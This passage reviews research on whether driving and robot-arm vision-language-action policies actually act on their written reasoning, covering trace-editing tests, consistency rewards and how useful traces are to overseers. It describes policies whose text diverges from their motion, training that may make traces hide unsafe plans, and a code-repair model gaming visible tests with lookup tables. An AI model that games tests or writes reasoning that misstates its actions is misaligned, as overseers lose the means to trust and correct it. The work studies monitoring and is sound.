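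CORA shows that a consistency reward can greatly reduce mismatches between the trace and the answer, often with slightly better answers. Cao and colleagues don't report editing a trace to see whether the answer changes, so the paper doesn't show whether the answer depends on the trace.

### Rewarding the trace in language models

Scores that involve editing the trace can also mislead once they become training targets. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tuned three language models to prefer traces that scored well on one measure of faithfulness, then tested them on others. Some measures damage the trace, for example by inserting a mistake, and check whether the model becomes less confident in its answer. Another paraphrases the trace and checks that the answer stays the same.

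Tuning for one such measure improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. Chance would give about 36, so the transfer is real but unreliable. Transfer was poor between inserting mistakes and paraphrasing, among other pairs. This makes sense because a model that becomes more sensitive to every change in its text would improve on the first and get worse on the second. When several measures improved together, the gains came mostly from better alignment between reasoning and answer, which is also what a consistency reward targets.

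Rewarding explanations can even make them less faithful. *Truthful or Fabricated?* finds this effect in preference optimisation, which trains a language model towards responses that a reward model rates highly. The reward model rates both the quality of the response and the appropriateness of the explanation, such as whether it appears unbiased. These goals can conflict when the language model's real basis for an answer would be rated as inappropriate. Rewarding a driving policy for citing approved causes could likewise make its explanations less faithful.

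Jia and colleagues instead change which parts of the model's output directly update its weights, without changing the reward. In one experiment, they gave a small language model arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time, and rewarded correct answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to follow the hint, usually without mentioning it. In their variant, CoT Gradient, only the tokens in the reasoning trace contribute directly to the weight updates. The model then mentioned the hint far more often and answered correctly more often when the hint was wrong.

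Another experiment tested how much the answer depended on the trace by changing the hint in either the prompt or the trace and measuring how far the answer shifted. After ordinary training, changing the prompt increasingly had the stronger effect. With CoT Gradient, changing the trace had at least about as much effect as changing the prompt. In a separate code-repair task, models trained with CoT Gradient still learned to pass the visible tests with lookup tables, but they revealed this in their traces more often.

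Related variants block the direct path from the prompt to the answer during training updates. A driving policy would need a partial block, because it still needs camera input to stop the car in the right place. The block would have to apply only to the choice of manoeuvre and not to the exact trajectory, but current action decoders produce both at once.

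## Testing whether the text steers the trained policy

A researcher can test whether a policy's text steers its motion by rewriting the text, keeping the images the same and letting the policy choose its action again. Manalu and colleagues did this with four driving policies and found mostly weak effects, while Trinh and colleagues found a large effect in a robot arm.

### Subtracting the effect of a paraphrase

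A policy can react to new wording even when the meaning stays the same, because different tokens produce a different internal state. Manalu and colleagues therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase of the same text. Write $a_{\text{self}}$ for the path that follows the policy's own trace in scene $s$, $a_T$ for the path after edit $T$, and $D$ for the average distance between two paths. The raw response to the edit is

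$$d_T(s) = D\big(a_T(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big),$$

and the effect of its meaning is

$$\Delta_T(s) = d_T(s) - d_{\text{paraphrase}}(s).$$

$D$ uses the same formula as ADE, but it compares two paths from the same policy, so it doesn't measure how good either path is. The policy generates both paths from the same scene and random seed.

Suppose a car is travelling at 8 metres per second towards a crossing. With invented numbers, the table shows how far it has gone after one, two and three seconds:

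| Condition | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Average distance from the original path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own trace, "Stop for the pedestrian" | 6.0 m | 9.0 m | 10.0 m | 0 |
| Paraphrase, "Halt for the person crossing" | 6.0 m | 9.3 m | 10.6 m | 0.3 m |
| Edit, "The road is clear, keep your speed" | 6.3 m | 10.0 m | 11.4 m | 0.9 m |
| Cameras blanked | 7.0 m | 12.0 m | 15.0 m | 3.0 m |

The meaning of the text moves the path by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 metres. Blanking the cameras moves it by 3 metres, so the meaning has 20% of the effect of the images. Manalu and colleagues use this percentage to compare policies.

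This car's motion depends on its text but doesn't match it. At a constant speed, the car would have travelled 24 metres in three seconds, but it travelled 11.4. The score measures how much the text's meaning affects the car's motion, so a separate check is needed to tell whether the car does what the new text says.

### Five edits on four policies

Manalu and colleagues made five kinds of edit:

| Edit | What happens to the text | Example |
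|---|---|---|
| Deletion | It disappears | An empty trace |
| Filler | Meaningless tokens of the same length replace it | A column of full stops |
| Swap | It receives a decision from another scene | "Slow down" for speed bumps becomes "accelerate" to keep up with a car ahead |
| Mistake | A language model changes the decision | "Nudge left" round a truck becomes "nudge right" |
| Negation | A fixed template contradicts the decision | "Stop" for a pedestrian becomes "proceed" because the path is clear |

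The swap, mistake and negation edits change the meaning of the trace. Deletion and filler test whether the policy only needs some text to be present. One language model wrote the paraphrases and the mistakes. A second model, from a different company, classified the decision in each trace to check that the mistakes and negations had changed it.

The four policies connect text to motion in different ways. AutoVLA writes its text and then its action tokens in one sequence. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 pass the internal state of their one-sentence trace to a separate decoder. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene, but its planner receives a single summary vector instead of the written answers. The tests used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset, with three random seeds.

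The table gives the average effect in metres after subtracting the paraphrase, with the percentage of the camera-blanking effect in brackets:

| Policy and dataset | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 (19%) | 0.393 (17%) | 0.012 (1%) | 0.196 (8%) | 0.016 (1%) |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 (7%) | 0.194 (8%) | 0.022 (1%) | −0.018 (−1%) | 0.107 (4%) |
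| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 (26%) | 0.440 (17%) | 0.112 (4%) | 0.261 (10%) | 0.037 (1%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 (7%) | 0.027 (1%) | 0.070 (2%) | 0.483 (15%) | 0.101 (3%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 (0%) | 0.098 (3%) | 0.475 (14%) | 0.639 (19%) | 0.600 (18%) |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to text with a different meaning. An empty trace is an unusual input for a policy that normally writes out its reasoning, so the effects of removing the text probably reflect reliance on the format. ORION reacted slightly less to a reversed decision than to a paraphrase.

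Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its sentence moved the path no more than rewording it did, while all three changes of meaning moved the path noticeably. The policy can apparently reach much the same action without its sentence, but a sentence that contradicts the images changes the path.

Even the largest effect is small for a driving decision. In Alpamayo-1.5, the mistake edit moved the end of a six-second path by 2.1 metres on average. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that kept going instead of stopping would end up more than 40 metres further on. Following many of the edits would take a smaller change, such as moving to the other side of the lane. An average of 2 metres could also come from either a small shift in every scene or the policy fully following the edit in one scene out of twenty.

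The edits changed more of the reasoning text for some policies than for others. Alpamayo's trace is a single sentence, so an edit changes all of it. In AutoVLA, the swap, mistake and negation edits changed only the block that justifies the action, and in ORION they changed only the justification that follows a recommended action. The remaining text could still support the original decision, which may be part of the reason these two policies responded weakly.

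### Agreement without dependence

Manalu and colleagues also measured agreement in the unedited outputs. For every trace that specified a move to the left or right, they checked which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM (93%) and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV (89%). Alpamayo-1.5 matched in 71 of 155 scenes (46%) and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121 (49%), both close to chance. ORION's traces specified a side too rarely to judge agreement.

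AutoVLA had the highest agreement between text and path, although changing the meaning of its text had little effect on the path. Someone who measured only agreement would rank its text as the most trustworthy of the three. The text and path probably agree because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, both can follow it without either affecting the other.

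The comparison is probably unfair to the Alpamayo models. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart at the median, which suggests many were turns, but Alpamayo's traces often describe nudges. On a road that bends to the right, a car can nudge left round a truck and still end up to the right of its original heading. Measuring sideways movement within the lane would avoid this. Some of the mismatches are still probably real, since dedarrow reported stated nudges that went the wrong way and caused collisions.

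In a separate test, Manalu and colleagues identified the object that each trace cited, erased it from every camera view that showed it and let the policy write a new trace. Erasing an object is difficult because a shadow or the glow of a tail light can still reveal it. They compared three editing tools and chose ObjectClear, which also removes such effects. Five annotators rated it 4.61 out of 5 on average. They prepared edited images for 157 objects cited by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 cited by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 cited by AutoVLA.

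The new traces never mentioned the erased object, which is good evidence that the text is grounded in the scene in this narrow sense. But the path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues describe such cases but don't report how common they were.

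### Two Alpamayo checkpoints

Comparing Alpamayo-R1, which had only supervised training, with Alpamayo-1.5, which also had reinforcement learning, comes closest to testing whether reinforcement learning makes a policy's actions depend on its stated reasoning.

The average effect of the three edits that change the meaning rose from 0.22 metres in Alpamayo-R1 to 0.57 metres in Alpamayo-1.5, or from 7% to 17% of the effect of blanking the cameras. The effect of mistakes grew by about a third, while the effects of swaps and negations grew six- to sevenfold. If reinforcement learning caused the change, it made the motion considerably more dependent on what the text means.

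Alpamayo-1.5's newer base model and larger set of reasoning traces could also have caused it. So could text-guided trajectory planning, which NVIDIA lists among the model's new features. Teaching a policy to follow written route directions could make its motion more sensitive to text in general, including its own trace, even without any reward for agreement.

Even if NVIDIA used the consistency reward on Alpamayo-1.5, the published version of that reward doesn't adjust the decoder that produced the tested paths. Agreement on left and right also didn't improve between the two models, though the test may be too crude to detect an improvement.

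Alpamayo-R1 responded to mistakes but hardly at all to swaps, perhaps because it gives little weight to text that doesn't fit the images. A swapped sentence often mentions something that isn't in the scene, whereas a mistake can keep the truck and change only the side. If this explanation is right, Alpamayo-1.5 would be easier than Alpamayo-R1 to correct by editing its text, but also easier to mislead with a false sentence.

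For a cleaner comparison, a researcher could use NVIDIA's published training scripts to train two copies of Alpamayo-R1 with the same data and driving rewards, adding the consistency reward for only one of them. Running the five edits on both would show how that reward affects how much the policy's actions depend on its stated reasoning.

### Contradictory rationales at a green light

The contradictory rationales in *CausalDriveBench* had no effect at all on Alpamayo-1.5, but the researchers tested them in a single scene, with a car accelerating straight through a green light. They tried five rationales while hiding the images, the car's recent motion, both or neither, and judged by eye whether the five paths spread apart:

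| What the policy could still use | OpenREAD | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Images and recent motion | No effect | No effect |
| Images only | No effect | No effect |
| Recent motion only | Some effect | No effect |
| Neither | Clear effect | No effect |

OpenREAD, another driving policy, seems to use the text only when it has little other input. Two general-purpose vision-language models also ignored the rationales when they had the images, and produced unusable paths without the images.

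The Alpamayo result is hard to reconcile with the average effects that Manalu and colleagues found. At a green light with an open road ahead, the images may determine the action so strongly that the text has no influence. But that can't explain the last row, where the policy had neither images nor recent motion. The replacement text may never have reached the decoder properly. Manalu and colleagues guarded against this by feeding each model's own trace back through the same route before they tested any edits.

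Another part of *CausalDriveBench* also suggests that text can change Alpamayo-1.5's path, although the text was in the prompt rather than in the trace. In 1,000 cases, the prompt described a change to the scene, such as a light turning red, and asked for the path that would follow. Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed nearly the same in 34.0% of cases, compared with 98.7% for ORION. It changed meaningfully in the right direction in only 16.8%, and some of the other changes may be random variation.

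*CausalDriveBench* also suggests that training for agreement can damage a model's understanding of causes. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of the benchmark's questions correctly, compared with 70.6% for Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model. The researchers assume that NVIDIA used the consistency reward and suspect that this reward tied the model's reasoning to typical driving. OpenREAD, which was rewarded separately for correct answers and accurate paths, scored only 2.3 points below its base model.

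This explanation is based on comparing three models with different training, and nobody retrained one of them with a different reward. Alpamayo-1.5 also scored below the 45.8% expected from random guessing. Lost understanding alone wouldn't usually push a model below chance, so part of the drop may come from a bias towards one answer or from incorrectly formatted answers, which the benchmark counts as wrong.

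### A policy that drives without looking

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, studied the same question by training policies with different inputs removed. They built a dataset of about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a collection of real drives. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning after being given the human driver's future path. Each policy could receive camera images and a text description of the car's current state, recent positions and navigation goal.

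The table shows driving scores over three seconds, where higher is better:

| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Writes reasoning, has all inputs | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Writes no reasoning, has all inputs | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Writes no reasoning, has no images | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Writes reasoning, has no recent positions | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| Writes reasoning, has no recent positions or current state | 57.7 | 81.3 |
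| Writes reasoning, has images only | 54.6 | 79.2 |

A policy given no view of the road drove as well as one that received the view and generated text about it. Removing the description of the car's motion worsened driving far more. In their *Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis*, Song and colleagues propose that the reasoning is a by-product of training and that the plan comes mainly from shortcuts such as the car's speed and recent positions.

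Manalu and colleagues object that these comparisons test whether learning to write reasoning improves driving, but don't show how a trained policy would act if its text were different. A policy could follow its text even if writing it doesn't improve its driving.

Song and colleagues also tested directly whether the text steers the policy's actions. In the policy that writes reasoning, they replaced the stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39 and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17. The scores would have fallen much more if the policy had followed the new decisions, so the text must have had little effect on its actions. The camera images also had little effect, since replacing them with a contradictory scene lowered the scores by 0.2 points or less.

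This shows a problem with measuring the text's effect relative to that of camera blanking. If a policy ignores its cameras, even a tiny response to the text would be a large percentage of its response to blanking. The effects in metres avoid this problem.

Another test reversed the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so that a car merging from the left appeared to be merging from the right. The planned manoeuvre reversed too, but in every output that Song and colleagues inspected by hand, the reasoning still correctly supported the original direction.

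They also measured the policy's attention while it writes the path. In the final layer, 27% went to the description of the car's state and goal, 19% to the reasoning and 2% to the images. They interpret this as a sign that the plan relies on the description. In the earlier layers they sampled, however, the reasoning received more attention than the description. A policy can evidently attend heavily to its text and hardly use it, so measuring attention is a poor substitute for editing the text.

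The attention measurements and the hand inspection used a version of the policy that had also been trained with GRPO. Song and colleagues present this training as an attempt to strengthen the link between reasoning and planning, but they rewarded only accurate positions, accurate speed and the right format, none of which requires the path to match the text. Their results show that rewarding good driving didn't make this policy follow its reasoning, but leave open whether a consistency reward would have.

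### A robot arm that follows its text

Trinh and colleagues found much stronger dependence in the robot-arm policy DeepThinkVLA. They changed the object named in the instruction, in the trace or in both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 attempts under each condition, spread over ten tasks, and always scored success on the original task:

| Instruction | Trace | Success |
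|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names the wrong object | 76.5% |
| Names the wrong object | Written from that instruction | 11.5% |
| Names the wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

Restoring the correct trace raised the success rate by 47.8 points, the difference between the last two rows. Only successes on the original task counted, so the gain also shows that the correct text moved the arm towards the right goal, which a measure of displacement can't show. All ten tasks improved, by between 10 and 87 points.

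The second row shows that a trace can also make the robot's behaviour worse. When the instruction was correct, a wrong trace lowered performance by 20.8 points. Trinh and colleagues examined five of these attempts on one task. Two failed, and both times the arm reached for the object named in the altered trace.

The correct trace only partly restored success, which stayed 38 points below normal. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. The instruction evidently still has a strong influence, although a conflict between the instruction and the trace could also confuse the policy.

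The experiment leaves some uncertainty about the size of the effect. Restoring the correct trace also removes a wrong one, and the experiment had no empty-trace condition to separate the two effects. The replacement text also contained its start and end markers twice, unlike text the policy writes itself. The extra markers may have changed the success rate somewhat, but they contain no information about which object to pick, so they can't explain the movement towards the right goal.

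The result also depends heavily on the tasks. They come from LIBERO-Goal, where only language identifies the goal. In an earlier run of the wrong-trace condition on all four sets of LIBERO tasks, performance fell by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the others. In LIBERO-Object, for example, each task has its own scene, so the policy may be able to recognise the task from the image.

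Like DeepThinkVLA, the robot policy GraspVLA follows its text. Trinh and colleagues cite TRAP, a study of attacks on such policies, which paired traces with instructions for a different task. GraspVLA completed the task in the trace 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction. Other policies in the study behaved differently, so not even all robot-arm policies depend strongly on the trace.

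### When the scene already determines the action

These results are fairly consistent if policies learn to use their text mainly where it adds information, as we would expect from the joint loss. Over three seconds, a car's speed and recent positions predict its path so well that the policy trained by Song and colleagues needed neither images nor reasoning. On LIBERO-Goal, the arm has to get the goal from words, and correcting CoRAct's very precise plans also had a large effect.

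This can't be the whole explanation. When DeepThinkVLA works normally, the instruction already identifies the task, so the arm could follow the instruction and ignore the trace, but the experiment shows that it uses both. The loss doesn't determine how a policy handles conflicting inputs, so the architecture and training details, which differ among all these policies, probably matter too.

To test the explanation directly in driving, a researcher could delete the trace, sample several paths for each scene, and separate the scenes where the paths agree from those where they split between two manoeuvres. If the explanation is right, editing the text should affect the car's path more in the second group. The researcher should also count how often the car carries out the manoeuvre in the edited text, since an average displacement can't show that.

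None of these tests shows how training for agreement between text and motion affects how much the motion depends on the text. Alpamayo-R1, OpenREAD and the policies from Song and colleagues had no reward for agreement. Alpamayo-1.5 may have had one, but only *CausalDriveBench* lists it, apparently based on the paper about the earlier model. Researchers tested only one trained version each of AutoVLA, ORION and DeepThinkVLA, so they can't tell which part of the training affected this dependence. The policy trained with Pinocchio and the half-billion-parameter model in NVIDIA's reward experiments would be better to test, because each has a counterpart trained without the reward for agreement.

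## What a safety statement from such a policy is worth as evidence

An overseer might rely on four kinds of statement in a trace: a forecast ("I will stop"), a report ("the path is clear"), a reason ("because of the child") or a refusal ("I will not do this"). One sentence can contain several. "Stop for the pedestrian" is a forecast and a reason, and the reason includes a report that a pedestrian is there. Training checks some of these more closely than others:

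| Statement | Training signals that check it | What an overseer can infer if the training worked |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | NVIDIA's matching rule, CoRAct's two rewards, Pinocchio's links to the waypoints | The planned motion probably includes a stop |
| Report | Pinocchio's link from image to description, NVIDIA's reasoning grade | The objects in the text are probably there |
| Reason | Pinocchio's links to and from the reason, NVIDIA's reasoning grade | There is probably a child, and a child would justify stopping |
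| Refusal | None | Nothing |

Forecasts are the best-supported statements, but they are the least useful to an automatic monitor, which can read the planned path directly. A forecast is more useful when it extends beyond the plan. For example, a robot arm might write "put the knife in the drawer" while planning only the next second of movement. None of these rewards would test the rest of that forecast, because each scores only the motion planned in a single rollout.

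A report that the path is clear is harder to check than a report of a cyclist ahead, because a critic has to look for objects that the text doesn't mention.

### How much a statement should change an estimate

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a statement supports the conclusion that the safe action will follow. It is how much more often the statement appears when the safe action follows than when it does not:

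$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{safe action})}{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{no safe action})}.$$

Multiplying the odds of the safe action by this ratio gives the odds after reading the statement. A ratio of 1 means the statement gives no information. Suppose a car fails to stop at one crossing in ten, so the odds of stopping are 9 to 1. A statement with a ratio of 2 raises them to 18 to 1, or one failure in 19. To get down to one failure in 1,000, an overseer would need a ratio of 111.

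The hazard test that Foutter and colleagues ran, with one danger painted into each of 66 road scenes, allows a rough calculation. Here the statement is text that earned full marks for its response to the hazard, and the safe action is a path that did. The calculation treats full marks on the joint score as meaning that both occurred:

| Policy | Text responded when the path did | Text responded when the path did not | Likelihood ratio |
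|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 5 of 21 | 7 of 45 | 1.5 |
| Model judge | 3 of 14 | 3 of 52 | 3.7 |
| ADE | 3 of 16 | 8 of 50 | 1.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 55 | 2.1 |

If an overseer read a good warning from the planner trained with Pinocchio, their estimate of the probability that the path responds would rise from 32% to 42%. For Alpamayo 1.5, it would rise from 15% to 27%.

The counts are far too small to rank the policies. One more joint success would raise Pinocchio's ratio to 2.1, and one fewer would lower it to 1.1. The ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 4, so the data don't even show that the planner's warnings are informative.

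The calculation may also undercount the scenes in which the text and path both responded, because the joint score included a scene only if they were also consistent with each other. If both had responded in eight scenes but Gemini had accepted only five as consistent, the true ratio would be 4.3. Foutter and colleagues could settle this by publishing the three scores for each scene.

### Writing "stop" without stopping

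Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, came closer to testing a forecast directly. In a driving simulator, they placed a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead of a car controlled by Alpamayo 1.5. When they turned the stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of traces that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the car's planned travel distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

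Cercola and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence, because turning the vehicle also changes the image. The car may already have been braking hard before the word "stop" appeared, since most plans in their other tests at 8 metres braked nearly to a stop, although too late to avoid the obstacle. The result shows that the text can change completely while the plan barely changes, but not that the policy wrote "stop" while planning to drive on.

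The policy can hit a stopped car even when it has time to react. In 24 simulated drives where the car ahead stopped and Alpamayo 1.5 had to brake, it slowed by about 2 metres per second and still hit the other car in 13. When Cercola and colleagues gave the decoder the obstacle's exact position and steered its trajectory towards stopping short of it, there were no collisions. They did not change the model's weights, so the decoder was already capable of braking in time.

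### How 95% agreement can hide 20 bad scenes

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scenes, 980 are routine, and in the other 20 a pedestrian steps out unexpectedly and the car must stop.

| | Writes "stop" and stops | Writes "stop" and drives on | Writes "go" and stops | Writes "go" and drives on | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 routine scenes | 190 | 10 | 28 | 752 | 96% |
| 20 dangerous scenes | 8 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
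| All 1,000 scenes | 198 | 22 | 28 | 752 | 95% |

Over the whole set of scenes, a written "stop" is strong evidence that the car will stop, but in the dangerous scenes it is no evidence at all. The policy writes "stop" in 88% of all scenes where the car stops and 3% of those where it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of about 31. In the dangerous scenes it writes "stop" every time, so the ratio is exactly 1. The car stops in 40% of those scenes, and an overseer who already knew that would learn nothing more about whether it will stop from reading the text.

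Training on average agreement gives little reward for fixing the dangerous mismatches. Correcting all 12 would raise the average from 95% to 96.2%, and correcting 12 routine ones would raise it just as much. A policy whose text and motion disagreed in all 20 dangerous scenes would still reach 98% if they matched everywhere else.

Real driving data can hide failures in the same way. In recorded scenes with a stationary object near the car's path, only 2.5% of the plans Cercola and colleagues sampled from Alpamayo 1.5 hit it. In simulated scenes with an obstacle in the lane, 58.1% did. The recorded objects were mostly vehicles parked at the kerb, which didn't require braking. Human drivers rarely get into the dangerous situation, so recordings contain few examples. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of such frames in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset.

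### Reports and reasons

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 reasoning traces that Alpamayo 1.5 produced, each with a planned path, in simulations reconstructed from real drives. They counted a trace as reliable if the scene supported it, the manoeuvre was safe and the stated reason justified the manoeuvre. Fifty traces failed, and 43 of those made at least one claim that the scene didn't support.

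The traces were least reliable for several of the manoeuvres that matter most for safety. Traces about following another car were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, compared with 16 of 42 for lane changes and 3 of 8 for yielding. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so these rates don't apply to ordinary driving. One annotator labelled most of the traces, and a second checked only ten.

False text does more harm when the policy's motion depends on it. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fewer than half of a driving policy's reasoning traces matched the scene, and shows that a wrong trace can lead to a wrong plan. It proposes a control that strengthens or weakens the trace's influence on the car's path. Weakening that influence would limit the damage from false text but also make the text worse evidence of why the car moved.

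An overseer can still learn something about the scene from a trace even when the car doesn't act on it. Cercola and colleagues used Alpamayo's text to trigger their braking guidance. The text called for caution in 55% of the scenes that needed guidance and 15% of ordinary ones, a ratio of 3.7. A detector that read the model's internal image representation did better, flagging 71% and 11%. Triggering on either one caught 87% of the scenes that needed guidance, with false alarms in 18% of ordinary ones, so the text caught some hazards that the detector missed. But with a stronger detector, adding the text raised the share of hazards caught by only 0.9 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 16.7 points. Text may therefore be most useful to overseers who can't inspect the model's internal state.

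A stated reason can be wrong even when what it reports is true. "I am stopping because of the child" implies that the car would not have stopped without the child, and neither Pinocchio nor NVIDIA's reasoning grade checks that. Cercola and colleagues removed Alpamayo's inputs one at a time in 120 recorded scenes. Taking away the car's recent motion changed its planned progress along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Swapping the trace had the smallest effect. The images had a larger relative influence on steering, so a visual reason for nudging left may be more credible than one for braking.

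Researchers disagree about how much this policy's text affects its driving. Yu and colleagues cite a finding from the VLADriveBench benchmark that reasoning affects actions in Alpamayo 1.5 but not in ORION.

### Stated refusals

A limited literature search found no test that checks whether a policy moves anyway after writing a refusal, whether or not the policy was trained for agreement between its reasoning and actions. For warnings, the hazard test is the nearest equivalent. Pinocchio's planner wrote a good warning in 12 scenes, but in seven of them the text and path together did not earn full marks.

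Existing work on refusal measures the robot's movements. *HazardArena* (2026) gave a real robot arm controlled by $\pi_0$ pairs of instructions that called for similar movements, one safe and one unsafe. After training on safe tasks only, the arm completed 39.6% of the unsafe ones. Adding demonstrations of refusal cut this to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks stayed about the same (46.0% before and 47.4% after).

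That is a large improvement in behaviour, but an unfinished task is not necessarily a refusal. *HazardArena* points out that a robot can begin a dangerous procedure and fail only because it drops something.

Policies also have trouble staying still. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six trained policies an empty instruction, and the robot started moving in every episode. Five of the policies often went on to complete a task nobody had requested. Further training to hold still stopped one policy from completing tasks when the instruction was empty or meaningless, but it didn't reliably prevent movement. The policy still started moving when given an impossible instruction.

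*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) found that several policies that avoided a prohibited task from the start still completed it when they took control midway. Others stopped dangerously, for example by dropping a bottle the robot was holding.

These results would complicate a consistency reward for refusals. A rule that rewarded stillness would suit an arm holding a bottle but not a car in moving traffic. A rule that rewarded any failure to finish the task would also reward dropping the bottle. Someone would have to specify which actions count as a safe refusal in each situation.

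A refusal also has to hold over many decisions. If a policy acts in line with its refusal at 95% of its decisions, and the decisions are independent, it has only a 36% chance of doing so 20 times in a row, although its agreement score for single decisions would still be 95%.

### Whether trained agreement helps an overseer

Some of the same evidence supports two opposing views of training a policy so that its stated reasoning matches its actions. One view is that this training lets an overseer use the text to monitor intended motion. The other is that it removes contradictions between text and action that would have warned the overseer.

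In Yu and colleagues' data, paths that contradicted the stated reasoning were more often unsafe. Among their 100 reliable traces, 26 had a path that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. The path contradicted the text in 78% of unsafe cases and 21% of safe ones, so a contradiction has a likelihood ratio of 3.7 as a warning of danger. In a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous or unusual scenes, ten contradicted their text.

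Supporters of training for agreement can point to the other 19 contradictions, in which the path was safe. An alarm on every contradiction would be false nearly three times out of four, and operators tend to ignore alarms that are usually false. If training removed the harmless mismatches, the remaining ones would be a stronger warning. A passenger or remote operator could also read one sentence more quickly than a list of waypoints. The text can serve this purpose if it predicts the motion, even if it doesn't cause it.

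The best argument for this training is that it can turn a contradiction into a safe action. All 100 traces in this group stated a safe manoeuvre. If a car that output "yield" but drove on learned to yield, the contradiction that warned of danger would disappear because the car had stopped acting unsafely.

Critics can reply that training may change the text instead of the action. The policy would then drive the same path but write "the road is clear". Cao and colleagues' model similarly rewrote its reasoning about the traffic cone but kept its answer. A trace that disagrees with the path provides a second assessment of the situation, and the reward discourages the policy from producing one.

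Applied to the 100 plans, the two possibilities look like this. The last row assumes that a path is safe if it carries out a safe stated manoeuvre:

| | Agreement | Unsafe plans | Unsafe plans that contradict their text |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 74% | 9 | 7 |
| Training changes only the text | 100% | 9 | 0 |
| Training changes only the motion | 100% | 2 | 0 |

The stated reasoning always matches the actions in both trained versions, but one version has nine unsafe plans and the other has two. Checking for contradictions between reasoning and action would not catch any of them. An overseer might still notice text that openly proposes an unsafe manoeuvre, as seven of the 150 traces did, but text such as "The road is clear, keep your speed" would give no sign of danger.

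Real training would probably change both the stated reasoning and the actions. In NVIDIA's experiment, adding the consistency reward brought the path closer to the human driver's, but it didn't reduce how often close encounters happened.

### Checks that would separate the two views

If supporters are right, a policy trained for agreement should produce fewer unsafe plans in dangerous scenes than a copy trained without that reward. If critics are right, it should produce about as many, but with fewer contradictions.

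The comparison needs a checker that nobody used in training. Yu and colleagues reconstructed NVIDIA's matching rule from its published description and found that it caught only 9 of the 26 contradictions that people had identified. It also flagged 22% of unsafe plans and 22% of safe ones, so it is useless as a safety alarm. NVIDIA's own version may work better, but a policy trained with a rule that misses this many contradictions could earn nearly full reward and still contradict itself often.

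Their best monitor gave a language model the text, the path and the car's position relative to the lane. It caught 21 of the 26 contradictions and raised 4 false alarms. The lane position matters because bends could mislead Manalu and colleagues' left-right test. In one example, the policy wrote "nudge left" and moved left within its lane, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading.

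Tests with edited reasoning traces would show whether the motion had come to follow the text. For safety, researchers should report edits toward caution separately from edits away from it. A car that brakes when its text is changed to "stop", but does not respond to a false "the road is clear", could still be corrected through its text and would be harder to endanger than one that responds to both.

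The editing procedure itself also needs checking. When Trinh and colleagues replaced a reasoning trace with an identical copy at one moment in a task, the robot's first action still changed by up to 0.024, about a quarter of its largest movement component. The text was the same, so its meaning can't have caused the change.

Researchers should score rare scenes separately, and they would need many of them. If text and motion agree in all 20 dangerous scenes tested, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 scenes without a mismatch. These scenes are also hard to judge. When Yu and colleagues asked a second annotator to check 19 candidates from their hazardous scenes, the annotator agreed in only 13 cases on whether the trace was reliable.

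Each dangerous scene should have a matching version without the hazard, as in the simulations by Cercola and colleagues. Otherwise, a policy that wrote "stop" and braked everywhere would get a perfect score.
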